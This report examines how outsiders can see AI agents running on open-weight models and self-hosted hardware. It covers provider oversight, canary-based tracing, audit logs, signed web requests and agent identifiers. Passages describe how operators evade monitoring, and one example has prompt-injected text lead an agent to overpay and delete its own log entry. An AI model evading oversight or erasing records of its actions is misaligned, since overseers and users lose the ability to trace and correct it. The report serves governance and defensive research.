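# Visibility into AI agents on open-weight models and self-hosted hardware

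## Why agents that people run themselves are hard to see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or online services with little human direction. A user who wants a cheap flight to Lisbon can have an agent search several sites, compare fares, fill in the passenger's details and pay. Some agents run on the servers of the company that sells them, while others run on hardware that the user owns or rents. Those on the user's hardware often use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

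Visibility means information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies will need this information because an agent can take many consequential actions before a human notices any of them, and because some harms emerge slowly. One example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period, with a bias that may show only when somebody compares many companies.

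### The three measures and the deployer

One of the three measures Chan and colleagues examined is the agent identifier, a marker on an agent's actions that shows an agent is involved and may show which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website's programming interface. The marker can point to an "agent card" with further facts, such as the underlying model, the tools the agent may use and the people responsible for it. If people report a scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

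Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen and stepping in when one breaks a rule. For example, a purchase above a set amount might wait until the user confirms it. Monitoring needs no stored record, which matters to business customers with confidential information. However, it catches only problems that a person or program can recognise immediately. Activity logs are stored records of selected inputs and outputs that let investigators work out later what an agent did and on whose instructions. If a harm develops slowly, the logs may have to be kept after the agent is gone.

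All three measures depend on the deployer, the organisation that runs an agent, or the model inside it, and serves it to users. The agent's inputs and outputs pass through the deployer's systems, so the deployer can add an identifier to outputs, check actions before they take effect and keep a copy. A website that the agent visits receives only the requests sent to it, not the instructions that led to them. Chan and colleagues also expected deployers to account for a large share of agent activity, since the most capable models of the time were available only through them and many users would find them more convenient than running a system themselves.

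The paper also considers people and companies that bypass deployers. They may download an agent and run it on rented processors or their own machines, or assemble one from several deployers' systems, so that each deployer supplies a part too minor to justify oversight. A malicious user could do this to avoid regulators' notice. Chan wrote in a blog post, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that it is then up to users to attach identifiers, run the monitor and keep the logs. Some users will not do so, and self-monitoring does nothing to stop deliberate misuse.

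The paper suggested that compute providers and the websites agents rely on might do part of the work, and it warned about privacy and concentrated power. It recommended further study, including of ways to limit the harm the measures could do, and did not call for adopting any of them immediately.

### One plane ticket, four set-ups

How much an outsider can see depends on where each part of the agent runs. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which sends the model the user's goal and a record of events so far. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a page of fares. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends it all back to the model. Each exchange with the model is a model call, and each action through a website or program is a tool call.

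If the user books the Lisbon flight through a vendor's hosted agent, the model and software both run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can apply all three measures without asking anyone.

In the second set-up, the user runs the software on a laptop and sends the model calls to an inference provider, a company that hosts the open-weight model and sells access to its outputs. The provider receives the text of each call, including the model's tool requests and the results the software returns. It cannot confirm what the laptop actually did, because the user's software may change a request, skip it or do something the model didn't request. It also cannot attach an identifier to the booking, because the laptop sends that directly to the airline's site.

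The third user rents a server from a compute provider and installs both the software and an open-weight model on it. The provider knows who pays for the server, how heavily its processors are used and which addresses it contacts. The provider does not normally read the messages between the software and the model, because both run on the rented server. The fourth user runs everything on a computer at home.

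In the last three cases the user can inspect everything, so the table lists only outsiders.

| Set-up | Model calls | Tool calls | Payment | User's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hosted agent | Vendor | Vendor; booking site, for requests sent to it | Vendor, if the agent enters the card details; booking site; card issuer | Vendor, from the account; booking site; card issuer |
| Own software, hosted open-weight model | Inference provider | Inference provider, as the model requests them and the software reports them; booking site, for requests sent to it | Booking site; card issuer; inference provider, if card details reach the model | Inference provider, from the account; booking site; card issuer |
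| Own software and open-weight model on rented processors | Nobody, unless the compute provider inspects the machine | Booking site, for requests sent to it; compute provider, connections only | Booking site; card issuer | Compute provider, from the billing account; booking site; card issuer |
| Everything on the user's own machine | Nobody | Booking site, for requests sent to it | Booking site; card issuer | Booking site; card issuer |

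The booking site and the card issuer have much the same information in every row. They know that somebody bought a seat, and the passenger's name and the card give them a person to ask. They may not know that an agent placed the order, and in the last row no other company knows it either. An investigator could probably still trace this ticket to a buyer, but no outsider's records would show what the buyer told the agent to do, which model chose the flight, or whether the same agent placed orders on fifty other sites that day.

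The user could also split the job among three companies' models, with one searching for fares, another checking the calendar and a third filling in the form. Each company would then see only a harmless-looking part of the job and would have little reason to treat it as the work of an agent with a credit card.

### The traces that remain outside

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outside investigator can still detect about AI systems that operate outside human control. It draws on existing literature and 14 interviews with practitioners in security, AI and investigation, and describes four deployment profiles. Two of them, agents that an organisation runs in a governed cloud environment and agents inside a vendor's product, leave rich records with the companies involved. The other two, hybrid and fully local, are the ones relevant to self-hosting.

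A hybrid agent keeps its software, memory and files on hardware the operator controls, while a model in the cloud does the reasoning. The second ticket set-up is one example. Another is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when it works on local files and sends its reasoning to Anthropic's servers. Every reasoning step produces a lookup of a known address and an encrypted web request to it, so anyone who can watch the network, such as an employer, can tell that a machine is contacting a model host, and when. This is weak evidence of an agent, because ordinary developers now send so much of the same traffic that, according to Bollinger and colleagues, only unusual scale or timing stands out.

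When an agent runs fully locally, no provider bills for the model's use and no third party handles the prompts. When the agent goes online, it can blend in with ordinary browsing. Bollinger and colleagues list two remaining traces: vulnerable software components that a coding agent introduces into public code, and data that leaks into public models or code through unsanctioned AI tools. They concede that both depend on how the agent is used. An agent that only books flights, for example, would be unlikely to leave either.

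Monitoring tools in the operating system's kernel can keep a detailed record, on the machine itself, of the files an agent accesses and the programs it starts. These tools resist tampering even if the agent tries to change its own logs. But reading the record requires privileged access to the computer, which in practice means the operator's consent or a legal power to compel access.

Several interviewees doubted that fully local agents matter much yet. A software engineer who builds AI products called models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart", and the interviews suggested that the hybrid arrangement is the usual one. But this part of the study drew on only four interviews, and the doubt is about reasoning ability, which may matter less for a fairly structured task such as buying a ticket. Bollinger and colleagues cite success rates above 95 per cent for web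 agents on structured tasks, although not specifically for models small enough to run at home. The software engineer also said that a local agent leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a person using the same machine.

### OpenClaw and the trouble with a log at home

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own devices and instruct through messaging apps, can run on a hosted model or a local one, and users can switch from hosted to local by changing the settings. The installer of OpenClaw 2.0, released on 31 August 2026, looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer and automatically configures what it can, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026).

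An agent could also use both hosted and local models. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026), which examines OpenClaw's source code, describes a component that picks a model for each request based on the user's configuration and which providers are available. In principle, one agent could use a hosted model to search for fares and a local one to pay, and the hosted model's provider would know only about the search.

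OpenClaw keeps an audit log, but Ge found that it sits in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent can overwrite or delete entries. Compromise is a realistic risk for agents that read web pages and email, because an attacker can hide text there that the model treats as instructions. For example, a fraudulent fare page might get the agent to buy a more expensive ticket from a particular seller and then delete the log entry, leaving the user with a card charge and no explanation.

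The operator is the other reason to doubt the log, since whoever controls the disk can edit the log, delete it or never turn it on. If the user and the airline disagree about whether the agent accepted a non-refundable fare, the airline has little reason to trust a file that the user could have rewritten. Ge recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, such as write-once cloud storage. That would protect the log from the agent, but on a self-hosted system the operator still decides whether to set it up. A vendor's log also has a weakness, since the vendor may have a stake in the dispute, but at least the customer doesn't hold the only copy.

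Ge's finding describes the code as of 5 March 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security and plugins among the changes in the later release. The log may therefore be harder for an agent to alter now, but the operator still controls the disk in every version.

### How much self-hosting there is

No reliable 2026 figure exists for the number or share of agents that people host themselves. The available counts cover only machines reachable from the public internet, so they miss those of careful operators. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Even so, *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that Censys found 21,639 exposed installations in its own internet scans on 31 January 2026.

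Later counts of OpenClaw installations differ widely. The security company SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 in February, but the security blog CyberDesserts found 63,070 when it ran a Censys query on 31 March (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the Censys result. Part of the drop since February may reflect operators who closed a port, which removes an installation from the count, but kept using the agent. About half of the installations in the March query were on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, so "self-hosted" often means a rented server. The totals do not show which of these agents used a local model.

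Popularity is also a poor guide to how many people run an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had passed 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, but people can star a project without installing it.

The best count of self-hosted models, as distinct from agents, covers Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. More than a third of them appeared only once. About 48 per cent advertised tool calling, which shows that the model can request tools but not whether an agent was using it. The researchers could not identify the type of network, let alone the owner, for 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the classification method. Ollama is closed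 to the internet by default, so the count misses private installations.

The share of open-weight use that goes through inference providers is equally uncertain. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) calls complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible" because so much of it may be local. The study uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many inference providers and handles just under 1 per cent of the market. Open models accounted for about 20 per cent of the text processed there. The sample is skewed towards open models because OpenRouter attracts users who are more willing than most to try them, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. In July 2026, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world AI use, in a report that draws on OpenRouter data. Those data exclude self-hosted models, a gap that *The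 Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes as most serious for small models, which people can run on ordinary computers.

Surveys have not shown how many people run agents on their own hardware. In May 2026 SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models, but it does not separate those who hosted the models themselves from those who paid a provider to do so. Developers commonly complained about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which fits a hypothesis in Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start hosting them. Fireworks, one of the inference providers that would benefit, says it processes more than 40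 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, but nobody has a comparable figure for models run on home machines.

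## The case for oversight by compute and inference providers

Many people who use open-weight models still rent a server or pay an inference provider. The case for oversight by these providers rests on most users continuing to rent, because the most capable models need processors that few can afford to buy. The providers could verify their customers, keep records of use, and refuse to serve anyone who runs agents without identifiers, monitoring or logs.

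### What a compute provider can find out

Chan and colleagues applied this reasoning to large deployments. Someone who runs thousands of agents can do more harm than someone who runs one, and uses enough computing power for the provider to notice. A large data centre spreads its costs over many customers, so renting may be cheaper than buying, which gives big operators a reason to stay with a provider. If the provider can tell that a deployment is large and consists of agents, it can ask the customer for proof of visibility measures.

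*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects the models and data on its machines from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information, such as how much computing power each customer uses, that investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and certain facts about their work, such as whether a model has the required licence. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. Governments already rely on private companies in this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks keep records to help prevent money laundering.

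Heim and colleagues expect that providers can use the billing details and hardware measurements they already hold to determine how much computing power a job has consumed and whether the customer is training a model or running one. That is not enough to identify an agent, because a shop with a chatbot and a travel company whose agents book flights are both running a model, and they differ in what happens to the model's output.

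According to Heim and colleagues, providers cannot currently verify detailed properties of a job without direct access to the customer's code and data. Providers would probably need the same access to confirm that a customer's monitor is switched on. One possible solution is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program and provides evidence of what is running. With further research, it might let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their work.

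### Customer checks and small model calls

Heim and colleagues propose a scheme for a small number of customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, although they note that the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate five million tokens a day for about $75. At that rate, it would cost roughly $27,000 a year, several hundred times less than the cheapest of those jobs.

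Know-your-customer checks, which require providers to verify their customers' identities, fit training better than everyday use. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that training customers are typically large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, whereas inference providers receive many small requests, many of them generated by programs. A provider could still verify each account holder once, at sign-up, but the account may belong to an app with thousands of its own users, and the holder's name does not show which calls come from an agent. Checking only customers who spend above a threshold would miss most individual agents, while checking everyone would include students who spend a few dollars a month.

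The US government first planned to make compute providers identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers who use computing power at the frontier scale. Ansari lists the order as revoked, so it no longer supports either requirement. Its reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU's AI Act, which is in force, has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither threshold counts the computing power used to run a model after training.

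### Is traffic to inference providers the best place to look?

Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to inference providers the most reliable detection point currently available. They reason that only a few companies can run frontier models, so an observer looking for hybrid agents' traffic would have few destinations to watch.

The claim comes from a cybersecurity director, one of four people interviewed for that chapter, who called this monitoring "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The director said a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors. The figure rises to 72 or more for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token but normally keeps all of them in memory. A software engineer in the same study expected rising hardware prices to push advanced AI further towards the cloud, and said the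 price of memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Another interviewee, a security engineer, described years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". The destination of a connection can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of agents on company laptops, that some agents reach models through resellers or through relays with unfamiliar addresses. Some providers also share a content-delivery network, and therefore internet addresses, with unrelated services.

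In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading proprietary ones, so an operator who wants a strong agent no longer needs a particular vendor but still needs the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. This agrees with the director's lower figure, and few people have such a server at home. The figure of 72 probably describes a system that serves many users at once, which a single operator would not need.

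A model with nine billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only 18 gigabytes and fits on one high-end gaming card. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) used a model of this size, Qwen 3.5-9B, to run an agent on web-security exercises they built. The agent chose its own tools and solved the exercise in 23 of 45 attempts. Nine of the 15 exercises were easy, and most took only two or three reasoning steps, so the result is weak evidence about long or difficult work. But it suggests that a model small enough for a home computer can handle some short tasks without supervision.

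*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the same Qwen family, which came with compressed versions for local use, as a sign that useful models no longer require powerful computers. If small models keep improving, providers will still be able to oversee the most capable agents at any given time, but tasks that need a rented server today will gradually move to machines that people own.

### Tracing an agent through a provider's logs

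Although an inference provider can link the text of each call to an account, its logs may be useless to a victim. Someone who receives a scam message from an agent cannot tell which account is behind it, and a provider cannot search millions of sessions for an unidentified agent. An internet address leads to a hosting company at best. Courts can order a provider to disclose records, but investigators must first know which provider to ask and roughly which session they want.

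Chocron and colleagues cite several cases, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. It happened in July 2026 during a model evaluation, and OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the response. A company would normally have logs of its own evaluation, but those logs help the victim only if someone knows the attack is connected to the evaluation.

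Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection. An authorised party places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and the provider looks for the signal in its logs. The procedure has four steps:

1. The authorised party receives a report of harm, works out what the agent reads and places the signal there. If an agent were flooding an airline's site with searches, for example, the airline could add a unique reference number to the fares it returns.
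2. It notes when the agent read the signal and sends the signal, with a short time window, to every participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the inputs of all sessions that were active in that window. The search takes place on the provider's own systems, so the authorised party does not see unrelated sessions.
4. The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the details to investigators under the appropriate legal process.

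The simplest signal is an exact string, such as a reference number. A signal can also be a pattern of meaning, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Such a pattern remains when software summarises the text. Many unrelated sessions may share one pattern, so the authorised party uses several at once and the provider requires a minimum number of matches.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic chats and forum threads, on 10,000 real web pages, and on the agent that attempted the security exercises. Searching for exact strings found almost every marked chat, with almost no false matches. The table gives results for patterns of meaning when nobody was trying to evade the search.

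| Test | Patterns placed | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 |
| Security exercises | 5 | 1 | 100% | Nearly none |

If 13,000 sessions were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1 per cent would put about 130 innocent ones on the list, and a large provider could have many more sessions than that. Exact strings are therefore the better choice when the agent's software passes text on unchanged. The researchers also did not fully test cases in which nobody can contact the agent directly and the authorised party must predict where it will go next.

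Searching for an exact string takes fairly little compute. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. Search time depends on how many sessions were active in the time window being searched, not on the size of the whole archive. At the same rate, searching a window with a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as the largest test. Searching for patterns of meaning requires an extra program to classify each session, and this benchmark did not measure that step.

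An operator who expects to be traced can alter incoming text before the model receives it, which often destroys exact strings. Patterns of meaning survived better in the tests, and attempts to remove signals could also remove information the agent needed for its task.

The method works for open-weight models when an inference provider runs them, but not for models run entirely on the user's own hardware. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often accept dependence on a provider to use better models. They cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. But vendors are much more likely to discover attacks that use their own models, so known cases probably understate the use of local ones.

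The provider must also still have the data. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option to retain nothing. If a victim reports an incident two months later, the logs may already have been deleted.

### When the deployer does not cooperate

Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, from counting the tokens in each request to shutting down a service. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, but this does not make them ready for regulators. For example, providers link requests to authenticated accounts, but this falls short of a full know-your-customer check. Of the other five, two could be ready in two to three years, two need more research and one is speculative.

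The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so it is weak evidence about smaller companies that specialise in hosting open-weight models. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and differed by one point on each of the other two.

Most of the 15 mechanisms work well only if the deployer cooperates. Ansari rated how well each mechanism holds up against people with different roles and resources who try to get around it. The table shows how many of the 20 were adequate against users of a service and against the deployer that runs it.

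| Who tries to get round the mechanism | Few resources | Moderate resources | Resources of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Operators who host their own model are their own deployers, so the second row applies to them. Ansari attributes the zero largely to a state's ability to run models on its own infrastructure, away from the platforms that carry out the checks. But anyone with a suitable computer can do the same with a small open-weight model. Ansari treats local hosting as a limit on the ratings and does not score it separately. Most of the nine mechanisms that work against a deployer with few resources would therefore not reach a hobbyist who runs everything at home.

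An inference provider that hosts a model keeps more control, even when a customer has modified the model. Retraining can remove the model's learned refusals, but the provider can still limit the customer's account, run a separate filter on outputs or suspend the customer.

### Checks built into chips

If a model runs outside any provider's service, only the hardware can provide a compulsory check. Gomes proposes using chips that can produce signed evidence of how they are used, a process called attestation. One design, FlexHEG, puts the AI chip and a processor that checks compliance in the same tamper-resistant enclosure.

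Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as approved instances, which would prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would also have to confirm their compliance at regular intervals, and a chip that missed a check would lose some capability but not shut down immediately.

These rules would reveal little about agents. They would show that a large training run took place or that an approved copy of a powerful model was running, but not whether that model was answering questions or buying plane tickets. The smaller models that people run at home would fall below the thresholds. The second rule also seems hard to apply to weights that people have already downloaded, unless their chips enforce it.

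Older chips would stay in use for years without the new features. Offline computers could use licences that the chip checks locally and the owner renews periodically, although this would slow enforcement. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than the technology, because the scheme depends on a handful of companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC.

### Employers and their own machines

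An employer can inspect the computers it manages without help from a chipmaker or a model provider. Canale and Soulis built a program called Agent Detector that looks for unapproved agents on Windows laptops. It checks which programs are connected to known AI services or to a model on the same computer, whether those programs also run commands, and which AI tools are installed. It does not read prompts or files. When it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

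The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, running the full set five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. With ordinary rights, it found all 12 agents in most runs. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same code as an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Agent Detector flagged none of them, while two simpler methods that looked only at behaviour flagged all three. An employer therefore needs to know which service a program is contacting to tell an agent from a harmless program that behaves the same way.

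The researchers ran all the tests on one workstation and corrected the detector after earlier versions missed four of the agents and wrongly flagged a harmless workload. The final score is therefore partly a check that the corrections worked. A single scan missed agents that were active only now and then about two times in three. In normal use the program scans once an hour, so if the scans were independent, all eight in a working day would miss such an agent about 4 per cent of the time.

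This approach can detect some fully local agents, which providers cannot detect. In testing, the detector found both a stand-in for a local model and a program that used it. However, it shows only that an agent is present, not what someone asked it to do, and it works only on computers that the employer controls.

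## The case for checks by websites, tools and payment services

Service providers run the websites, tools and payment systems that agents use, so they could refuse any agent that does not identify itself, wherever its model runs. For example, an agent on a home computer can run without an inference provider, but it still needs an airline to book a flight. In all four ticket set-ups, the booking site receives the agent's requests and the card issuer handles the payment.

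### Access in exchange for an identifier

Chan and colleagues suggested such checks in their 2024 paper on visibility. Their example is a bank that admits agents only if they carry an identifier from a trusted deployer, which it could do without inspecting anyone's computer. The identifier could also confirm what the agent is allowed to do, such as make payments.

Services can also do some of the monitoring and logging. Each site's log covers only activity on that site, but if an agent used the same identifier everywhere, an investigator could combine the logs of fifty sites and find that the same agent had placed an order on each.

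An agent can avoid such a check by using the website as a person would. Chan and colleagues expected many users to choose programming interfaces anyway, because these are more convenient and efficient for software. This argument was stronger in 2024, when agents struggled with ordinary web pages. According to Bollinger and colleagues' figures, web agents now rarely fail at structured tasks, so many may no longer need a special interface. Services will probably have to offer identified agents something extra.

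### Why an operator would show an ID

Chan, Kolt and colleagues considered what might persuade people to use identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Their proposed ID refers to one instance of a system, roughly one chat session or one running agent with one user, and can link to information such as past incidents. An airline can already cancel the access key of an agent that floods its site with searches, but the hotel site the agent visits next can't use that key to identify it. A shared ID could let both sites recognise the agent.

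A service could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send. If a visitor fails a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, the service could ask the visitor to show an ID or accept restrictions. Governments could require banks to request IDs for large transactions. The researchers recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access.

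In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, and each ID links back to the original agent. When victims complain, the police can follow the links to the user. The researchers concede that the police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also run the agents privately and supply no IDs, so the telephone company would have to refuse service to agents without them.

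*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more attractive incentive: a separate channel for agents, with simpler pages and higher limits on requests. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, an airline could close that channel while people kept booking through the ordinary site. The paper also warns that services might have to act soon, before agents become good at using human interfaces.

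The same paper distinguishes between knowing who is responsible for an agent and knowing how the agent behaves. Identity binding deals with responsibility by verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions. The airline need not learn the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if a dispute required legal action, much as a licence plate lets the authorities find a car's owner. Banks already verify their customers' identities, which leaves the step of linking those identities to agents. Fraud also gives online platforms a financial reason to want identity binding. One person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

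A certificate describes an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. Certification is harder to arrange for self-hosted agents. An auditor can cover every agent a company runs by examining the company's procedures, but thousands of people who modify their own agents would each need a separate check. Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, for example, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Services therefore have a better chance of learning who is responsible for a self-hosted agent than whether its monitor works.

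The law could also encourage identifiers. Chan and colleagues proposed that it could take visibility measures into account when determining how liable a user is for harm. If services require identifiers, they could start with dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and with business use.

### How an agent signs a web request

An agent can put its name in a request header, but any other program can copy the name. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature to the request. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025.

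The method uses a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures and stays secret, while anyone can use the public key to check them. To request a page of fares to Lisbon, an agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent's operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on a web domain that the operator controls.
2. The agent's software composes a short text containing the airline's domain, the time and an expiry time, and signs it with the private key.
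3. The software sends the request to the airline with the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the location of the public key.
4. The airline's server gets the public key, rebuilds the text from the request and checks that the signature matches. It rejects a signature that has expired or that names another site.
5. If the signature is valid, the server applies the airline's policy for agents from that domain. It might admit the agent, slow it down or turn it away.

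A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the private key and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. If the key belongs to OpenAI, the airline can conclude that the request came through OpenAI's system, but not that the passenger approved the fare or that the agent is following its instructions. A missing signature proves very little, because people's browsers don't sign requests this way either.

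Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also use the method without anyone's permission, since signing requires only keys and a domain. Each operator would need a separate key, because if OpenClaw's developers put one private key in the download for everyone, any program could use it to pose as OpenClaw. The airline would not have to trust a signature from an unfamiliar domain, which would show only that the same party had come back. That is enough for the airline to keep a record of the operator's conduct and block a nuisance, but a blocked operator can buy another domain for a few dollars.

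### Payments by agents

Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. With such a system, the airline and the card issuer would know that an agent ordered the ticket to Lisbon, which they may not know otherwise.

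An individual with an eligible card can use Agent Pay, but it is less clear whether they can use it with a home-made agent. The banks and the merchant can recognise an agent only if something distinguishes its payment from the cardholder's own. A vendor can arrange that for its product, but no company has an obvious duty or reason to do so for self-hosted software.

The operator can also give the agent an ordinary card number to type into the airline's form, and the payment then looks like any other. The bank might ask the cardholder to approve it in an app, which would show that the cardholder agreed to the purchase but not that an agent had chosen the flight. Payment schemes can therefore give good information about the agents that join them, but a self-hosted agent can pay without joining.

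### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few agents identified themselves in a way that websites could verify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that seven published both a stable name for their requests and the internet addresses they used. A site can check that a request using the name comes from one of those addresses, which makes the name harder to fake. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and connected from residential or local addresses.

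For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. They relied on public documents and developers' corrections and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose this without documenting it. Some services want more disclosure. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because it did not identify itself.

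The index covers publicly available products that need little configuration. Of the 30 products, 23 were fully closed-source, and almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Agents that people build around open-weight models may behave differently. They are likely to have residential IP addresses because they run at home, even if nobody is trying to disguise them. But a popular open-source project could turn on signing by default and reach every new installation without waiting for dozens of companies to agree.

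### Who vouches for a self-hosted agent

A website that recognises OpenAI's key relies on OpenAI to vouch for its agent. Reid and colleagues point out that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, a body that grants identifiers and vouches for them. A commercial company has no incentive to vouch for agents it does not control. If airlines required identifiers, people with self-hosted agents might have to switch to a vendor's product or lose access.

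Chan and his co-authors suggested a remedy modelled on Let's Encrypt in both of their 2024 papers, and Reid and colleagues use the same model. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit organisation that issues free certificates, which websites need for HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A program on the website's server proves that it controls the domain, for example by placing a particular file on the site, and receives a certificate without human review. A similar issuer could work with the software that people use to run agents, so that OpenClaw, for example, could request an identifier during installation.

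Suitable technical formats for such credentials already exist, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues reported that no widely trusted issuer had emerged and that nobody had both the authority and the funding to create one. They suggested that a standards body might create one with government money.

The comparison with Let's Encrypt has a weakness, however. A program can check control of a domain in seconds, and an HTTPS certificate does not show that the site's owner is honest. An automated issuer for agents could just as easily confirm that an operator holds a certain key. But an airline with a disputed booking wants to know who will pay, and finding that out requires an identity check, which costs money. A free identifier would therefore give the airline much less than the bank in Chan's example demands.

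The issuer would also need a way to withdraw an identifier if someone stole its key or used the identifier for fraud. In a decentralised system, the issuer doesn't know every site that might accept the identifier, so it can't warn them all. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly. If an identifier lasted one day, a thief could use it for a day at most, but an agent that watched fares for six months would have to renew it about 180 times. Reid and colleagues consider short-lived credentials a poor fit for long-running agents. Software could handle the renewals, but it would keep renewing a hijacked agent's identifier until somebody noticed.

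#### One person with many identities

Free identifiers would also let one person collect many of them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people the agents acted for, according to Reid and colleagues. That would average about 88 agents per person, though the true average could be lower because some agents may belong to people the researchers could not identify.

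Someone with 88 agent identifiers could get around a rule limiting each agent to one seat reservation. They could also use 87 of the agents to post good reviews of the other one, which would then look trustworthy to a site that counted customer reviews.

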